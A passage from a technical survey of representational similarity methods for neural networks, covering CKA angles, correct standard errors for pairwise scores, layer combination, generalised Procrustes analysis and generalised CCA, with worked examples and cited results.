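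The positions can also serve as inputs to ordinary statistical methods. Regression on them predicted where brain regions sit in an anatomical hierarchy. For the image networks, regression predicted test accuracy moderately well even from the first layer, which has the same design in every network and so can differ only through training.

Distances from a proper metric are mutually consistent but can still be wrong. In the earlier example of unrelated narrow and wide models, the biased CKA scores correspond to angles of 78° for two narrow models, 66° for a mixed pair and 37° for two wide ones. A clustering algorithm would therefore still group the wide models together. The arccosine of debiased CKA avoids this error and still obeys the triangle inequality, because debiased CKA is also a cosine between two tables.

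A metric also does not recover information that is missing from every table of pairwise scores. In the two families of three models where only one family has a feature common to all three models, every CKA angle within each family is 60°, so both families have the same tree and the same map. A metric does make it possible to define an average model as the one with the smallest total squared distance to the others, but finding it requires the representation matrices themselves.

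### Why averages look too certain

Researchers often summarise a family of models by its average pairwise score. Ten models have 45 scores, but these are not independent. Each model contributes to nine of them, so one unusual model lowers nine scores at once. Dividing the scores' standard deviation by √45 to get the standard error, which is the typical error due to the choice of models, is valid only for 45 independent measurements.

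A simple model of the scores makes the effect clear:

sᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the true average, uᵢ measures how similar model i tends to be to other models, and eᵢⱼ is the part specific to the pair. Let σᵤ and σₑ be the standard deviations of u and e. Each of the M models appears in M − 1 of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so its uᵢ enters the average with a weight of 2/M. If the u and e terms are all independent of one another, this gives

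variance of the average = 4σᵤ²/M + 2σₑ²/(M(M − 1))

Suppose σᵤ and σₑ are both 0.05. A single score then has a variance of 2σᵤ² + σₑ² = 0.0075. Treating 45 scores as independent gives a standard error for their mean of √(0.0075/45), or about 0.013, but the correct value is √(0.001 + 0.000056), or about 0.032. The mean of the 45 scores is about as precise as the mean of seven independent scores.

| Models | Scores | Standard error if the scores were independent | Correct standard error |
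|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.0025 | 0.014 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 0.0006 | 0.007 |

The gap widens with more models, because the number of scores grows with the square of the number of models. With ten models in each of two families and average scores of 0.60 and 0.66, the difference is 1.3 standard errors by the correct calculation, but the simple calculation gives 3.3, which looks conclusive.

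The remedy is to resample models and let the scores follow:

1. Draw M models at random from the M available, allowing repeats.
2. Look up the scores for every pair drawn, leaving out any pair that matches a model with itself.
3. Average these scores.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times, and use the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

This requires no new comparisons between representations. With only ten models the result is rough, but it accounts for the main source of uncertainty. If several models are fine-tuned copies of the same original, the researcher should resample the originals, because their copies are not independent either. If the ten models are the only ones of interest, their average has no sampling error from the choice of models.

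The same principle applies to testing whether models are more similar within two families than between them. A researcher can shuffle the family labels among the models and recompute the difference each time. Shuffling the labels of individual scores would repeat the mistake of treating scores that share a model as independent. With five models in each family, there are only 126 distinct ways to split the ten models into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, however many inputs or layers the comparison uses.

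Regression can also account for the fact that each model appears in many pairs. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* uses 276 pairings of 23 language models to relate the CKA of two models to how well they cooperate in games. The regression includes a separate random term for each member of the pair, which accounts for a model's general tendency to do well or badly.

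### Which layers stand for the whole network?

So far, each model has had a single representation matrix. Real networks have many layers, and a score for two whole networks has to combine them somehow. The multi-agent study used two methods. Its main score is the average CKA over every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other:

global average = Σᵢⱼ CKA(Xᵢ, Yⱼ) / (L₁L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of layers. This score can fall below 1 for two copies of the same model, because a model's early and late layers differ from each other. The language model phi-4 scored 0.92 with itself.

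That makes the global average hard to interpret. Suppose one network has feature a in its first layer and b in its second, and another has a in both layers. The first network scores 0.5 both with itself and with the second network. One correction is to divide the score between two networks by the square root of the product of each network's score with itself, which gives 1 for identical networks and 0.71 for this pair. The corrected score is the cosine between the two networks' average similarity tables (after scaling each layer's table to length one), so its arccosine obeys the triangle inequality.

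The second method matches each layer to its most similar layer in the other network, averages those scores for each network, and then averages the two results. Identical models now score 1, but the arccosine of this score is not a metric. Suppose three networks have layers (a, a), (a, b) and (b, b). The middle network scores 0.75 with each of the other two, and those two score 0 with each other. The angles are therefore 41°, 41° and 90°, which violate the triangle inequality because the two smaller angles add up to less than 90°.

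In the multi-agent study, the researchers found with both methods that similar models cooperated better but produced less novel writing together. The associations were strongest when the researchers used only the first third of the layers. Averaging over all layers can therefore reduce the influence of the layers that matter most to the question.

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combine each network's layers before comparing networks. Their approach comes from diffusion geometry, which studies a dataset through random walks among its points. Here the points are the inputs, and the walk tends to move between inputs that a layer represents as similar.

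1. For each chosen layer, compute the centred similarity table.
2. Multiply the table by a small number and add 1/n to every entry, so that no entry is negative and every row sums to one. Each entry is now the probability of stepping from one input to another.
3. Multiply the tables of all the chosen layers together. The result describes a walk that takes one step according to each layer.
4. Compute CKA between the combined tables of the two networks. Khandait and Gerken call this measure AD-CKA, where AD stands for alternating diffusion.

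AD-CKA can be calculated without the random walk. The added 1/n disappears when CKA centres the tables again, and the multipliers cancel, so AD-CKA depends only on the product of the layers' centred similarity tables. This product keeps what the layers have in common. If one layer has the features 3a and b and the next has 3a and c, their tables are 9aaᵀ + bbᵀ and 9aaᵀ + ccᵀ, and the product is 81aaᵀ, which contains neither b nor c.

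Multiplying tables also increases the influence of high-variance features, which worsens CKA's tendency to underweight low-variance ones. A feature with nine times the variance of another in every layer counts 81 times as much after two layers and 59,049 times as much after five. Khandait and Gerken also report that long products lose their useful signal to rounding errors, and they combine at most eight layers.

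The theory behind alternating diffusion assumes that the features specific to each layer are independent once the shared content is known. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that this is an idealisation, because each layer is a function of the one before. They evaluated the method on the accuracy and output tests of the *ReSi* benchmark. The table gives some of the rank correlations, including those for AD-DistCorr, which replaces CKA with distance correlation.

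| Difference predicted, and network | CKA | Best of 24 existing measures | AD-CKA | AD-DistCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BERT | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, SmolLM2 (language) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Outputs, BERT | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Outputs, SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy, ResNet18 (images) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy, VGG11 (images) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
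| Accuracy, ViT B32 (images) | −0.26 | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.28 |

The gains are mostly in language models, and are inconsistent even there. Each correlation comes from the 45 pairs among only ten networks, so small differences such as 0.57 against 0.58 are not meaningful. Khandait and Gerken also used different layers for different tests. For BERT, they combined five layers spread through the network to predict accuracy, but only the last two to predict outputs. They describe these layers as the most effective for each test, so choosing them may explain some of the advantage over measures that always use the final hidden layer.

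AD-CKA has a stronger result on the stress tests of Ding and colleagues, where no earlier measure did well. Its rank correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.41 on the antonym test and 0.20 on the number test, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for CKA.

Combining each network's layers first also reduces the number of comparisons. Ten networks of ten layers each require ten combined tables and 45 comparisons, whereas comparing every layer with every layer of the other networks requires 4,500. But the final step still compares only two networks at a time.

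### Fusing several measures into one table

The clusters can also depend on which measure is used. In *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) scored 35 image networks with seven measures rather than one. They combined the seven score tables by similarity network fusion, a method biologists use to combine several kinds of molecular data. The measures were SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA, linear CKA, Procrustes alignment, RSA, linear regression and soft matching, which pairs individual units but allows one unit to partially match several others.

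1. Turn each table into distances by subtracting the scores from 1, averaging the two directions where a measure is not symmetric.
2. Convert the distances into affinities with a bell-shaped curve, which makes the affinity fall steeply as distance grows. The width of the curve depends on how close each model's five nearest neighbours are.
3. For each measure v, make a full table P⁽ᵛ⁾ of these affinities and a sparse table S⁽ᵛ⁾ that keeps only each model's five nearest neighbours.
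4. Replace each P⁽ᵛ⁾ with S⁽ᵛ⁾ × (average of the other measures' tables) × S⁽ᵛ⁾ᵀ, and repeat several times.
5. Average the resulting tables and run hierarchical clustering.

In the fourth step, two models receive a high affinity under one measure if their neighbours are similar under the other measures. Links that appear under several measures grow stronger, while weak links that appear under only one tend to fade.

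Wu and colleagues judged each table by how well it separated known families, defined by architecture and training method. Their main statistic, d′, is the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. RSA scored 3.95, linear CKA 3.91, soft matching 3.59, Procrustes alignment 2.96, regression 2.09, projection-weighted CCA 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. The fused table scored 11.84 and also did better than a plain average of the seven tables.

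Some of that increase would occur even if fusion added no information. Suppose two pairs of models have similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, and every model's nearest neighbours are 0.2 away on average. The second step turns this twofold difference into a ratio of nearly 150 to 1, and the repeated averaging over neighbours then makes the groups more uniform. Wu and colleagues compared the fused table with single measures and a plain average, none of which had gone through these steps. Running the procedure on CKA alone, with step four averaging only over the CKA table, would show how much of the increase comes from combining measures.

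This objection applies less to their test on brain recordings, because it compares the result with known anatomy. In that test, the fused table was better than any single measure at matching the same visual area across people and at recovering the order of areas along the visual pathway.

The clusters were partly unexpected. Supervised networks, which learn from labelled pictures, grouped by architecture. Self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, mostly formed one cluster that included both convolutional networks and transformers. Only masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture, fell outside this cluster and grouped with ConvNeXt and Swin, two designs that mix convolutional and transformer features.

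All 35 networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the analysis mainly used the layer just before the output. Wu and colleagues also caution that the clusters depend on which measures are included. RSA and linear CKA are equivalent under suitable centring, and the two versions of CCA agree closely, so the seven tables are not independent. If too few inputs or a few dominant pictures distort several measures in the same way, the shared error will count as agreement when the tables are fused.

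## Can all the models be placed in one shared space?

Procrustes alignment gives both a distance between two models and a rotation from one model's activations to the other's. Researchers use these rotations to translate between models, for example to apply a classifier trained on one network's activations to another's. Aligning every pair among ten models requires 45 separately fitted rotations, and nothing guarantees that they are consistent with one another. The alternative is to rotate each model once, into a shared reference space.

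### Maps that disagree when chained

The three models with no feature common to all three show how separately fitted maps can conflict. Model 1 has a unit for a (cat or car) and a unit for b (black or white), model 2 has b and c (facing left or right), and model 3 has a and c. The best rotation between any two models lines up the feature they share, so it must also map their remaining units to each other, even though those units represent unrelated features.

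| Route from model 1 to model 3 | Where the a unit ends up | Where the b unit ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | a | c |
| Through model 2 | c | a |

The direct map gets the cat-or-car unit right, but the route through model 2 gets both units wrong, even though each step used the best available rotation. If every feature has length one, the squared error is 2 for the direct map and 4 for the chained one, and 4 is also the error for two models with nothing in common. Achara and colleagues call this a failure of cycle consistency, and warn that it makes translation through several models unreliable even when every pairwise map does well on its own test.

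A shared reference space removes the conflict. Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be rotations that carry the three models into the shared space. The transpose of a rotation undoes it, so the map from model 1 to model 3 is T₁T₃ᵀ. Going through model 2 gives

T₁T₂ᵀ × T₂T₃ᵀ = T₁T₃ᵀ

because T₂ᵀT₂ = I. The route no longer matters. Ten models need ten maps instead of 45, and an eleventh model needs one new map instead of ten.

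The rotations have to line the models up as well as make the maps between them consistent. Consistency alone is easy to get, since leaving every model unrotated also produces maps that never conflict, but those maps would be useless.

### Generalised Procrustes analysis

John Gower published generalised Procrustes analysis (GPA) in 1975. *Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment* (2019) describes its usual purpose, which is to align three or more shapes, each marked with the same landmark points, to their mean shape. With neural networks, the shared inputs take the place of the landmarks. GPA looks for one rotation or reflection Tₘ per model and one consensus matrix C that minimise

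Σₘ ‖XₘTₘ − C‖²

The rotations depend on C and C depends on the rotations, so the algorithm alternates between them.

1. Centre the columns of each representation matrix. Many researchers also scale each matrix to length one, so that a model with large activations does not dominate.
2. Give all the matrices the same number of columns, either by adding columns of zeros to the narrower ones or by reducing each to the same number of principal components.
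3. Choose a starting C, such as one model's matrix or the mean of all of them.
4. Rotate each model towards C. If XₘᵀC has the singular value decomposition PΣQᵀ, the best rotation is Tₘ = PQᵀ.
5. Replace C with the mean of the rotated matrices.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until C hardly changes.

Neither step 4 nor step 5 can increase the total error. To place a new input in the shared space, a researcher prepares its activations in the same way and multiplies them by Tₘ.

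The consensus is the average model, which can be defined because Procrustes distance is a metric. For this reason, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) call it a barycentre in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*.

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brains. Two people's brains may carry the same information in different fine-scale patterns, so matching their anatomy point by point does not match the information. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that gives each brain its own transformation into a common space and preserves the dissimilarities between that brain's response patterns. The basic equation in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* has the same form as GPA, with a model matrix that is the mean of the transformed brain matrices. The paper applies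 this equation to many small patches of cortex, combines the results into one transformation for the whole cortex, and uses the transpose of that transformation to map other people's data into an individual's brain.

*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) applied the shared response model, a relative of hyperalignment, to ten artificial networks. In the shared space, the table of similarities between two networks' responses looked much like the table within a single network.

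### Why the constraint makes it joint

Although GPA compares each model with a consensus, its objective is a sum over pairs. Write Zₘ = XₘTₘ for the rotated matrices, and let C be their mean. Then

Σₘ ‖Zₘ − C‖² = (1/M) Σ ‖Zₘ − Zₙ‖², summed over all pairs m < n

Expanding both sides confirms this. The left side is Σ‖Zₘ‖² − M‖C‖². The sum over pairs is MΣ‖Zₘ‖² − ‖ΣZₘ‖². Since ΣZₘ = MC, dividing this sum by M gives the same expression as the left side.

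GPA therefore adds up the same squared distances as 45 separate Procrustes fits would, but it gives each model only one rotation, which it uses to compare that model with all nine others. This constraint is enough to distinguish the two families of three models that have identical score tables. The table below gives the sum of squared distances over the three pairs.

| | Separate rotation for each pair | One rotation per model, two columns | One rotation per model, three columns |
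|---|---|---|---|
| Family one: {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} | 6 | 6.80 | 6 |
| Family two: {d, a}, {d, b}, {d, c} | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In family two, GPA puts d on the same axis for every model without conflict. In family one, following the best pairwise maps from model 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 turns a into b, a rotation of 90 degrees. GPA's total error is smallest when this rotation is spread evenly, which leaves each shared feature 30 degrees out of line between the two models that have it.

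Padding every model with an empty third column removes the conflict, because a, b and c can then each have their own axis. The total error no longer distinguishes the families, but the consensus matrix does. It contains d at full length in family two, and nothing longer than two thirds of that length in family one, because each feature is missing from one of the three models.

The separate fits give a total that can never exceed the total under one rotation per model, so if GPA matches the total for the separate fits, no better solution exists.

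### Does joint fitting translate better?

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPA with separate maps on five small language models. Four were transformers and the fifth was Mamba, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of looking back at every word. The researchers wrote two sets of short texts and averaged each model's activations over the words of each text. They fitted the maps on 128 texts at a time and tested them on 32 others, checking whether a text's activation from one model landed nearest to the same text's activation from another. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

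| Layers compared | GPA | Separate linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, first set of texts | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Final layer, second set of texts | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| A quarter to three quarters of the way through, first set | 0.26–0.40 | 0.56–0.67 |

This comparison changes both whether the models share a space and the type of map, because GPA uses rotations and the separate maps were unrestricted linear regressions. A rotation in the 100 dimensions that GPA used has 4,950 free parameters. A linear map between two layers of 2,048 units has about 4.2 million, and the researchers had only 128 texts to estimate it from. GPA's advantage at the final layer may therefore come from having fewer parameters to estimate. In the middle layers, where the models differ more, a rotation is too restrictive and the linear maps perform much better.

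Achara and colleagues used rotations for both the separate and the joint fits, which isolates the effect of fitting jointly. They took sentences from talks in ten languages, with a separate language model for each, and tested how often a sentence in one language retrieved its translation in another. Separate rotations succeeded 43.0% of the time on average, and GPA 43.3%. For the worst pair of languages, the figures were 23.0% and 23.6%. With only three languages, the averages were 57.1% and 57.2%. Here the shared space made the maps consistent without noticeably changing their accuracy.

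### Rescuing a weakly matched pair

Joint fitting should help more when two models are hard to match directly but each can be matched to others. Achara and colleagues tested this with two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and replaced 85% of the training pictures for these two models with black-and-white outlines. They then trained a linear classifier on one model's activations and applied it to the other's mapped activations, using ordinary test photographs.

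The direct rotation between the two weak models did poorly. The researchers then added models trained on the original photographs, refitted the shared space each time, and translated between the weak pair through it. Accuracy rose with every addition. They explain this as triangulation, in which the added models help determine how each weak model should be oriented.

A table of pairwise scores could not have produced this result, because adding other models to the table doesn't change the score for the weak pair. But the added models had also learned from ordinary photographs like those in the test, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of having more models from the benefit of having better-suited ones.

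### Adding a model to a fixed space

A new model can be added to the shared space by keeping C and the existing rotations fixed and fitting one rotation for the new model, which takes less computation than refitting everything. In four tests on CIFAR-100, with three or five models already in the space, Achara and colleagues found that this did slightly better than fitting the new model to each existing model separately, and that refitting the whole space did better still.

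They also tried a longer sequence, starting with ten image models and adding ten more one at a time. They compared the extended space with a complete refit after 1, 3, 6, 9 and 10 additions, and the average difference in accuracy was 0.002. With all 20 models included, classifiers transferred between models had an average accuracy of 62.6%.

That is good evidence that a reference space built from ten image models can also be used for ten more. The added models included larger networks and some with different training methods, but all processed the same photographs. A space built from one type of model might not work as well if most of the models added later were of another type.

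### When the consensus is weak

A consensus is useful only if the models agree on something. Achara and colleagues removed the healthy models and built a space from only two networks, a ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer, while increasing the share of outline drawings in the fitting data.

They also tested geometry-corrected Procrustes alignment (GCPA), their extension of GPA. It trains a small network, shared by all the models, that moves each input's direction in the shared space towards the average direction across models. The training includes a penalty for moving an input far. Because the correction is not a rotation, chained maps are no longer guaranteed to agree.

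| Method | Accuracy with half outline drawings | With three quarters | With outline drawings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation | 69.9% | 63.0% | 3.6% |
| GPA | 71.9% | 67.0% | 3.5% |
| GCPA | 64.3% | 56.8% | 1.5% |

GCPA failed first, because it pulled both models towards an average that did not mean much. GPA kept working until no ordinary photographs were left, at which point every method fell almost to chance. In the earlier experiment with the weak pair, GCPA also did badly while the pool was small, but it overtook GPA once enough stronger models had joined.

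By the pairwise identity, GPA and the separate rotation minimise the same quantity when there are only two models. GPA's lead of two to four points in this table must therefore come from details of the fitting, so differences of that size between the two methods are weak evidence for joint alignment in other experiments too.

### Agreement on a single input

Once every model is in the same space, researchers can compare them one input at a time. Saha and colleagues define the agreement on input j as the average cosine between the models' rotated activations:

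Sⱼ = average over all pairs of models m and n of cos(row j of Zₘ, row j of Zₙ)

A high score means the models place this picture in nearly the same direction. The score table has no such score for individual pictures, because each entry is averaged over all the inputs.

The researchers' main pool had 21 supervised image networks, from the 2012 convolutional network AlexNet to large vision transformers. They fitted the rotations on 45,000 ImageNet pictures and tested them on 5,000 others. For each test picture, they took one model's position in the shared space and found the nearest position from another model.

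| | Lowest of the 21 models | Highest | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture is the nearest | 64% | 87% | 0.02% |
| Same picture is among the ten nearest | 87% | 95% | 0.2% |

Rotation alone thus accounts for a large part of the difference between these networks, but not all of it. Along matching axes of the shared space, a model's activations correlated with the other models' at only 0.35 to 0.53 on average. Retrieval can succeed at that level because the right picture only has to be closer than the other 4,999.

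The agreement scores were also fairly stable across different pools of models. Saha and colleagues computed them separately for pools of convolutional networks and transformers, supervised and self-supervised models, large and small models, and random mixtures. The pictures on which models agreed were mostly the same from pool to pool. Pools of untrained networks gave largely unrelated scores, so the pattern depends on learning. Several pools share models, which raises the correlations between them, so comparisons between pools with no model in common are the most convincing. The comparison of large and small models is hard to check, because the appendix lists the same seven transformers, with identical results, for both the "big" pool and the supervised transformer pool.

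Hosseini and colleagues tested whether agreement among a pool of models extends to a model outside it. They used the distance between each model's rotated activation and the consensus, which statisticians have long obtained from GPA. With four large vision transformers and 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, they ran GPA on three models, measured how much these disagreed about each picture, and then measured how far the fourth model was from their consensus. The correlations between the two measurements ranged from 0.21 to 0.43, so disagreement among three models only weakly predicts a fourth model's distance from their consensus. One of the four models was also a fine-tuned version of another.

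### Which pictures do models agree on?

In the study by Saha and colleagues, the pictures with the highest scores were clear examples of their category, and those with the lowest were cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. Agreement correlated strongly with prototypicality, which measures how close a picture lies to the centre of its category in a network's feature space. It also rose with the number of models that gave a picture the same label, whether or not that label was correct.

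Part of the link with prototypicality may be geometric. Averaging over a category cancels out much of what is peculiar to individual pictures, so category centres should be easier to align than individual members. Pictures near a centre would then score highly simply because they are near it.

Using a separate collection of object photographs, the researchers compared the scores with how well people remembered each picture, how consistently they named it, and how easily they recognised it. None of the three was significantly related to agreement between models. A relationship could still exist, but this result is a reason not to treat the score as a general measure of how hard a picture is.

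They also scored six-word sentences by how much pools of language models agreed on them. Agreement was higher for predictable sentences (a correlation of 0.19 after allowing for other properties) and for sentences that are easy to picture (0.14). Technical statements and fragments of web text were among the lowest-scoring sentences.

An average over pairs of models hides some of the same information for a single input as it does for a whole dataset. Suppose eight of ten models place a picture in one direction and the other two place it in a second direction at right angles to the first. The average cosine is 29/45, or 0.64. The average is also 0.64 if every pair of models has a cosine of 0.64. Each model's distance from the consensus distinguishes the two cases.

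### Where the shared space can mislead

GPA may stop at a local minimum, a set of rotations that no single step can improve even though a better set exists. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this for their version. A simple precaution is to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total. Comparing that total with the total from separate rotations shows how much lower it could still go.

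Unequal widths are harder to handle. Klabunde and colleagues note that direct alignment requires the same number of units in both models. Zero-padding keeps all the information but leaves a narrow model with zeros in many of the dimensions that wider models use. Using principal components avoids this but discards weak directions, which may matter. When Achara and colleagues aligned nine models of pictures, text and speech, they retrieved the matching item 48.3% of the time with padding and 53.7% of the time with principal components.

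The consensus is an average, so the most common type of model dominates it. Suppose nine models have features a and b and a tenth has a and c. On the second axis, the consensus is 0.9b + 0.1c. The squared distance from the consensus is 0.02 for each of the nine and 1.62 for the tenth, so the tenth is nine times as far away. With five models of each type, all ten would have the same squared distance, 0.5. A model can therefore look unusual simply because the pool contains few others like it. Of the 21 networks in the main pool of Saha and colleagues, 14 are convolutional. One remedy is to give each family of models the same total weight in the mean. Hosseini and colleagues were concerned that a single outlying model could distort the average disagreement, so they repeated their analysis with the first principal component of the distances.

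A model's results depend on which other models it is grouped with. ResNet-50's activations for a picture were correctly matched to other models' activations for the same picture 87% of the time in the main pool, 96% among supervised convolutional networks and 99.6% among ResNets. Adding a model can also change the results for the others. Achara and colleagues added models one at a time to a GCPA space of five transformers and measured how accurately activations could then be translated between the original five. Adding a large self-supervised transformer raised accuracy by 1.5 points and adding a ResNet-50 raised it by 1.3, while adding a ResNet-18 lowered it by 0.2. Adding models trained on outline drawings lowered it by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

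The shared space also depends on the inputs used to fit it. Saha and colleagues present their score as independent of the surrounding pictures, which is true only once the rotations are fixed. When they left all the birds out of the fitting data, the scores for bird pictures were largely uncorrelated with those from a fit that included birds. The same happened with other animals. Gabriel and colleagues fitted a space on eight kinds of mostly ordinary English text. Matching among ten candidates was 90% correct for commands and lists, which were not in the fitting data, but only 30% correct for mathematical expressions. In a separate comparison, adding program code and foreign-language text to the fitting data raised accuracy on those kinds of text from 45% to 84% and lowered it by two percentage points on the original eight.

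Finally, a rotation carries every feature of every model into the shared space, including those that no other model has. This preserves each model's own geometry, but the unshared features make it harder to match models. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) tested networks that analyse microscope images of tissue. It found that Procrustes alignment preserved each model's neighbourhoods best but matched images across models less well than generalised CCA, which keeps only the directions that the models share.

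## Which directions do all the models share?

Generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) looks for directions that three or more representations share. Paul Horst extended CCA to several sets of variables in 1961, and Jon Kettenring compared the main ways of doing so in 1971. Recent work on neural networks uses two of these methods, MAXVAR and SUMCOR.

### Coordinates closest to every model

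MAXVAR looks for r common coordinates, the columns of a matrix G, that are as close as possible to a linear map of every model. If Xₘ is the centred representation matrix of model m and Wₘ is its map, Chanda and Madiraju write the problem as

minimise Σₘ ‖XₘWₘ − G‖², subject to GᵀG = I

The constraint rules out the useless solution in which G and all the maps are zero. The rest takes four steps.

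1. Hold G fixed. The best map for each model is then a linear regression that predicts G from the model's units, so XₘWₘ = PₘG, where Pₘ is the model's projection matrix.
2. Take one column g of G, which has length one. Model m reproduces a share gᵀPₘg of its variance, which leaves an error of 1 − gᵀPₘg.
3. Add the errors of all M models. The total is M − gᵀSg, where S = P₁ + … + P_M.
4. This total is smallest when the columns of G are the r eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues.

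Each eigenvalue divided by M, the number of models, is the average R² with which the models predict the corresponding direction. An eigenvalue near M means that the direction is present in all the models. In the two families of three models with identical score tables, the largest eigenvalue is 3 for the family with a common feature and 2 for the other. With two models, each leading eigenvalue is 1 + ρ, where ρ is a canonical correlation, so GCCA reduces to ordinary CCA.

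S has one row per input, so it can be very large. The matrix E = [E₁ … E_M] contains the models' orthonormal bases side by side. Since S = EEᵀ, it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the smaller matrix EᵀE, which has one row per basis direction. For example, six of the tissue-image models that Chanda and Madiraju studied have 6,144 units in total. With 35,000 training images, S has 35,000 rows, but EᵀE has at most 6,144.

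Achara and colleagues find the same directions by minimising Σ‖EₘΦₘ − EₙΦₙ‖² over all pairs of models, subject to ΣΦₘᵀΦₘ = I. They prove that the solution comes from the smallest eigenvalues of MI − EᵀE, which correspond to the same directions as the largest eigenvalues of S. As with GPA, the sum over pairs is a joint objective because each model uses the same map in every pair.

GCCA, like CCA, is also insensitive to scale. If ten image models each encoded a picture's average brightness in a thousandth of their variance, brightness would still get an eigenvalue of 10. To tell whether a common direction is important in the models, a researcher needs both the eigenvalue and the share of each model's variance that lies along g, which is ‖gᵀXₘ‖²/‖Xₘ‖² for model m.

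### Adding up correlations instead

SUMCOR maximises the sum of the pairwise correlations between one combination of units from each model:

maximise Σ corr(Xₘwₘ, Xₙwₙ), summed over all pairs m < n

SUMCOR requires every model's combination to have length one, while MAXVAR, in the form that Achara and colleagues use, fixes only the total length across models, so a model that lacks a direction does not have to contribute to it. The stricter constraint also makes SUMCOR harder to compute. For three or more models, one eigendecomposition is generally not enough, and algorithms that improve one model's weights at a time can stop at a local maximum.

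Suppose three of five models share a feature a exactly. Each of the five also has its own version of a feature b. Any two versions have a correlation of 0.4, and no version is correlated with a.

MAXVAR ranks a first, with an eigenvalue of 3, and the common part of the b features second, with 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. In SUMCOR's best solution, the first three models combine a, with a weight of about 0.75, and their own b, with a weight of about 0.67, while the other two use b alone. The ten pairwise correlations then add up to 4.2, compared with 4.0 if every model used b alone.

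Neither method's leading direction is the best answer to what all five models share. Two of the models lack *a* entirely, but SUMCOR still blends it into its result. The models' separate R² values are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 for *a*, and 0.52 in all five models for the common part of *b*. An eigenvalue well below M can mean either that some models lack the direction or that all of them have it only in part, so researchers should report the separate R² values too.

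### When every direction looks shared

MAXVAR finds perfect agreement between any models when each layer has as many units as there are inputs and the units' responses span every centred pattern. Each projection matrix then leaves every centred pattern unchanged, so every such pattern, even a centred list of random numbers, has an eigenvalue of exactly M. Kornblith and colleagues proved the pairwise form of this problem for measures that are unchanged by any invertible linear map.

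The trouble starts with narrower layers. M subspaces of k dimensions, in a space of n − 1 dimensions, must share at least Mk − (M − 1)(n − 1) of them. Even without an exact overlap, GCCA searches for the patterns that suit all the models best, and some will suit them well by luck. For large random layers of equal width, random matrix theory gives the largest eigenvalue as approximately

λ ≈ 1 + (M − 2)α + 2√((M − 1)α(1 − α)), where α = k/(n − 1)

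until α reaches (M − 1)/M, after which it is exactly M. The table applies this to ten unrelated models with 512 units each.

| Inputs | Largest eigenvalue, out of 10 | Average R² of that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 5,120 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2,048 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 1,024 | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| 569 or fewer | 10.0 | 1.00 |

Even with twice as many inputs as units, ten random layers will appear to share a direction with an average R² of 0.8. Adding models lowers this figure only gradually, to 0.64 with fifty.

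Chanda and Madiraju encountered the pairwise version of this effect when they compared six models that summarise a whole microscope slide in 512 to 1,280 numbers. On 369 slides of colon cancer, projection-weighted CCA was 1.000 for all 15 pairs, while linear CKA ranged from 0.36 to 0.74. On a larger set of 2,162 slides, the CCA scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, but the five highest were all for pairs that included the model with the most units. They therefore treat the CCA scores with caution.

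Several precautions help:

- **Reducing each model first.** Keeping only the leading principal components of each model lowers α. It also throws away any shared direction that has low variance.
- **Regularisation.** Replacing Pₘ with Xₘ(XₘᵀXₘ + κI)⁻¹Xₘᵀ multiplies each variance pattern by s²/(s² + κ), where s is its singular value. Weak patterns then count for less, and no eigenvalue can reach M. A very small κ changes little, though.
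- **Held-out inputs.** A researcher can fit the maps Wₘ on some inputs, apply them to others and measure the correlations there. For unrelated layers these will be close to zero, however high the eigenvalues were.
- **Shuffled controls.** Reordering the inputs separately for each model and refitting shows what eigenvalues the same layers produce by chance. If the shuffled eigenvalues also reach M, the analysis needs more inputs or fewer dimensions.

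Held-out inputs are the most informative of these, because they test the maps themselves. Both of the main comparisons of shared-space methods use them.

### Retrieval across ten languages

Achara and colleagues also ran GCCA and GCPA, their geometry-corrected version of GPA, in their sentence-translation test. The table gives the share of correct retrievals on test sentences.

| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages | Worst pair among 10 |
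|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotations | 0.571 | 0.471 | 0.430 | 0.230 |
| GPA | 0.572 | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| GCCA | 0.628 | 0.531 | 0.487 | 0.288 |
| GCPA | 0.637 | 0.553 | 0.503 | 0.314 |

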